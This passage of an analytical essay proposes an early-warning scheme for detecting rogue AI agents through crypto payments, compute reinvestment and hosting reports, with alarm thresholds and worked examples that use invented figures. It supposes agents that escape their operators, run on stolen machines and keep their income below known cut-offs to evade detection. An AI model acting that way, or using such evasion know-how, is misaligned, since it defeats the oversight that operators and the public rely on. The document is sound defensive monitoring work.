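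The worst result was for BestMixer, a service designed to hide where money had come from. Rogue agents that tried to hide would probably resemble BestMixer more than a market with public listings. Chainalysis accepts many misses to keep false positives low, because its police customers need evidence that will stand up in court. An early warning system can tolerate more false positives, provided that someone reviews each case before anyone acts on it.

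No rogue agents with known income seem to be available for a back-test. The nearest substitutes are agents whose operators later admitted losing control, or criminal groups that ran automated wallets and reinvested their earnings. Analysts can replay the public ledger up to any past date, but they also have to remove wallet labels added after that date. Otherwise the measure would appear to identify a group months early because it used names that became public only after the arrests. Analysts then record how much the group was earning when the measure would first have flagged it.

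Back-tests are likely to overstate how well a measure works, because they include only solved cases and omit groups that nobody has found.

### Estimating how many cases two lists miss

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases both lists missed. Biologists use it to count animals, and *From Blackbirds to Black Holes* (2017) explores its use in astronomy. Suppose one team finds 120 suspect wallets, a second team finds 80, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 80, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all suspect wallets, there are about 800 in total.

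This simple estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small. Chapman's formula corrects for that:

(120 + 1) × (80 + 1) ÷ (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 753

The two lists together contain 188 different wallets, so about 565 are on neither. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 174 and a plausible range from roughly 400 to 1,100.

The formula assumes that the two lists are independent, that every wallet is equally likely to be found, and that the population doesn't change between the counts. Suspect wallets could easily break all three assumptions:

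- **Both lists find the same easy cases.** Suppose 800 wallets are easy to find and another 2,000 are so well hidden that neither team can find them. If the first team finds 15% of the easy ones and the second finds 10%, the lists will contain 120 and 80 wallets, with about 12 in common. Chapman's formula again gives 753, although the true number is 2,800.
- **The lists search different places.** If one team covers mostly Base and the other mostly Solana, few wallets can be on both lists, and the estimate will be too high.
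- **Wallets come and go.** Since most x402 sellers on Base don't last from one month to the next, lists from different months would have little overlap even if both teams were thorough. They should cover the same few weeks.

The first problem is the most dangerous because it makes a hidden population look small. Using a different kind of evidence for each list should reduce it, such as payment records for one and hosting companies' abuse reports for the other, although a group that avoided both would still be missing. The teams should also count groups instead of single wallets. The result is a number of suspects, so if only one in ten is rogue, 753 suspects would mean about 75 rogue wallets.

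### An alarm rule fixed in advance

After these tests, and before seeing the month's data, analysts should write down what will count as an alarm. The rule proposed below has two responses. *Review* means analysts examine a group by hand and ask exchanges or hosts about it. *Action* means a host temporarily suspends the group's machines, keeps its records and asks the operator to come forward.

| Evidence | Response |
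|---|---|
| Total ownerless income is at least two error widths above the forecast | Review every group that earned more than $5,000 |
| A group's compute spending is at least 80% of its outside income, and its GPU-hours have risen for three months in a row | Review the group |
| A credible report that doesn't rely on payments, such as firewall alerts or linked hosting accounts | Review the group |
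| Rising GPU-hours and reinvestment as above, plus an independent report of this kind about the same group | Act |
| An organisation confirms that it has lost control of an agent | Act, whatever the payments show |

Under this rule, payment evidence alone is never enough to act on, because most ownerless wallets are likely to be innocent. But evidence from outside the payment system can be enough on its own, since an agent running on stolen machines may have no payments to examine.

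The costs of the two kinds of error determine how strong the evidence should be. Suppose, with invented figures, that finding a rogue group one month earlier saves $200,000. If a review costs $2,000 in staff time, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the group is rogue exceeds 1%. Wrongly suspending a legitimate customer might cost $50,000 in lost business and compensation. Action is then worthwhile only if

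chance that the group is rogue > 50,000 ÷ (50,000 + 200,000) = 20%.

If the response were a permanent shutdown that cost an innocent business $800,000, the chance would have to exceed 80%. A reversible response lets investigators act earlier and on weaker evidence.

A numerical example can also illustrate the case for combining evidence. Suppose 2% of the groups that pass the wallet tests are rogue. Suppose also that high reinvestment with rising GPU-hours appears in 60% of rogue groups and 10% of innocent ones, and a credible outside report in 30% of rogue groups and 3% of innocent ones. The likelihood ratios are then 6 and 10.

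| Evidence about a group | Chance that it is rogue | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the wallet tests only | 2% | None yet |
| High reinvestment and rising GPU-hours | 11% | Review |
| Outside report | 17% | Review |
| Both, if independent | 55% | Act |

A 2% chance would justify a review on cost alone, but analysts may not have time to review every such group, so the rule requires a further sign. The last row assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent. They might not be. For example, a host might report a group only because an analyst had asked about it, and that report would add very little. If an outside report were only twice as likely for a rogue group as for an innocent one that also reinvested heavily, the chance would be just under 20%, too low for action.

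### Applying the rule to one month

In an invented example, analysts forecast $40,000 of ownerless income for a month, with a typical error of $10,000, and then measure $68,000. The measured income exceeds the forecast by $28,000, or 2.8 times the typical error.

| Group | Outside income | Compute spending | Ratio | GPU-hours | Other evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $21,000 | $20,000 | 0.95 | Up for three months | Host reports eight linked accounts | Act |
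| B | $19,000 | $4,000 | 0.21 | First month | None | Review |
| C | $6,000 | $5,800 | 0.97 | Up for three months | None | Review |
| D | $2,000 | $14,000 | 7.00 | First month | None | None yet |
| E | $0 | $0 | – | None bought | Company confirms that it lost control of an agent | Act |
| Small wallets | $20,000 | $0 | – | None bought | None | None |

Group A meets the test for action. The eight accounts are in unrelated names but start the same software within seconds of one another, and the host noticed this before anyone asked about the group. The host suspends the machines and preserves their logs. Deleting everything would be hard to justify with a 55% chance that the group is rogue, because the owner could still be a small company that opens accounts carelessly.

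The analysts review Group B and find that it is a new online shop with a known owner. Without the shop's $19,000, ownerless income is $49,000, less than one error width above the forecast. A legitimate business therefore caused the unusually high total, and the analysts would have noticed Group A without it. Group C has the same spending pattern as Group A, but the analysts have no outside evidence about it, so they ask its host whether a real customer is behind it.

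Group D could be a startup living on investors' money or a rogue group spending its starting funds. The rule does not flag it yet, which may be a mistake, but will trigger a review if its GPU-hours rise for two more months. Lowering the requirement to two months would catch such groups sooner but would add many new companies to the list. Group E does not show up in either payment measure, and investigators know about it only because the company reported the loss.

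If forecasting errors followed a normal distribution, total ownerless income would trigger a review by chance in about 2% of months, or once in nearly four years. False alarms would probably be more frequent because x402 trade is so erratic. The analysts should record the outcome of every review so they can gradually replace the invented percentages with measured ones.

### What changes when the rule is public

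Publishing the rule lets others check it, but it also lets rogue agents and their helpers learn what to avoid. Foley and colleagues measured how quickly criminals can change their behaviour. In August 2016 the darknet market AlphaBay began accepting Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides more about each payment than bitcoin does. Before the change, illegal users made about 217,000 bitcoin transactions a day. Afterwards, that number fell by about 90,000 relative to legal users. Foley and colleagues caution that other markets may have begun accepting Monero at about the same time and that some users may have later returned to bitcoin.

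More recently, sanctioned groups shifted towards other services after exchanges tightened their checks. TRM Labs found that flows between these groups and centralised exchanges fell by nearly 30% between 2024 and 2025, while their flows through decentralised services and high-risk services without identity checks rose by more than 200%. An analyst who watched only centralised exchanges would have thought the groups' activity was declining.

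A rogue agent could avoid part of the rule by keeping its income below a known cut-off, but it can't run more copies without more computing power. The published rule could therefore describe the types of evidence while an auditor kept the exact cut-offs secret. To prove later that they hadn't changed the rule, the analysts could publish a cryptographic hash of its full text, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered a word. After a year they could release that text and start using new cut-offs. The identities of the planted wallets should stay secret until the test ends.

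Secrecy has drawbacks too. A business that doesn't know why its machines were suspended can't easily show that the analysts made a mistake, so it should at least learn which type of evidence led to the decision and have a quick way to appeal. Publicity would also lower leakage, because legitimate companies that knew ownerless wallets attracted reviews would have a reason to register their agents with a verified owner.

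### Who holds the data

No single organisation has everything the rule needs:

| Data | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Stablecoin payments | Anyone, from the public ledger |
| Customer identities and links to bank accounts | Exchanges and custodial platforms |
| GPU-hours and linked accounts | Hosting companies |
| Lost agents and stolen model weights | AI companies and other operators |
| Fraud complaints and suspicious bank payments | Police and financial intelligence units |

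TRM Labs leaves crimes that begin in ordinary currency out of its total because measuring them would require records from exchanges and national financial intelligence units, which are not consistently available. It also runs the Beacon Network, which immediately alerts exchanges when law enforcement flags an address. A similar system for rogue agents could include hosting companies, which the reinvestment test and most of the outside reports depend on.

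Such a system could work without pooling everyone's records. An analyst could send an exchange or host the addresses of one suspicious group and ask whether one of its verified customers had recently confirmed control of the agent. A yes-or-no answer would settle many reviews without revealing the customer's name, and investigators could seek a court order in the remaining cases. The exchange or host would have to answer quickly, because a rogue group could keep growing in the meantime.
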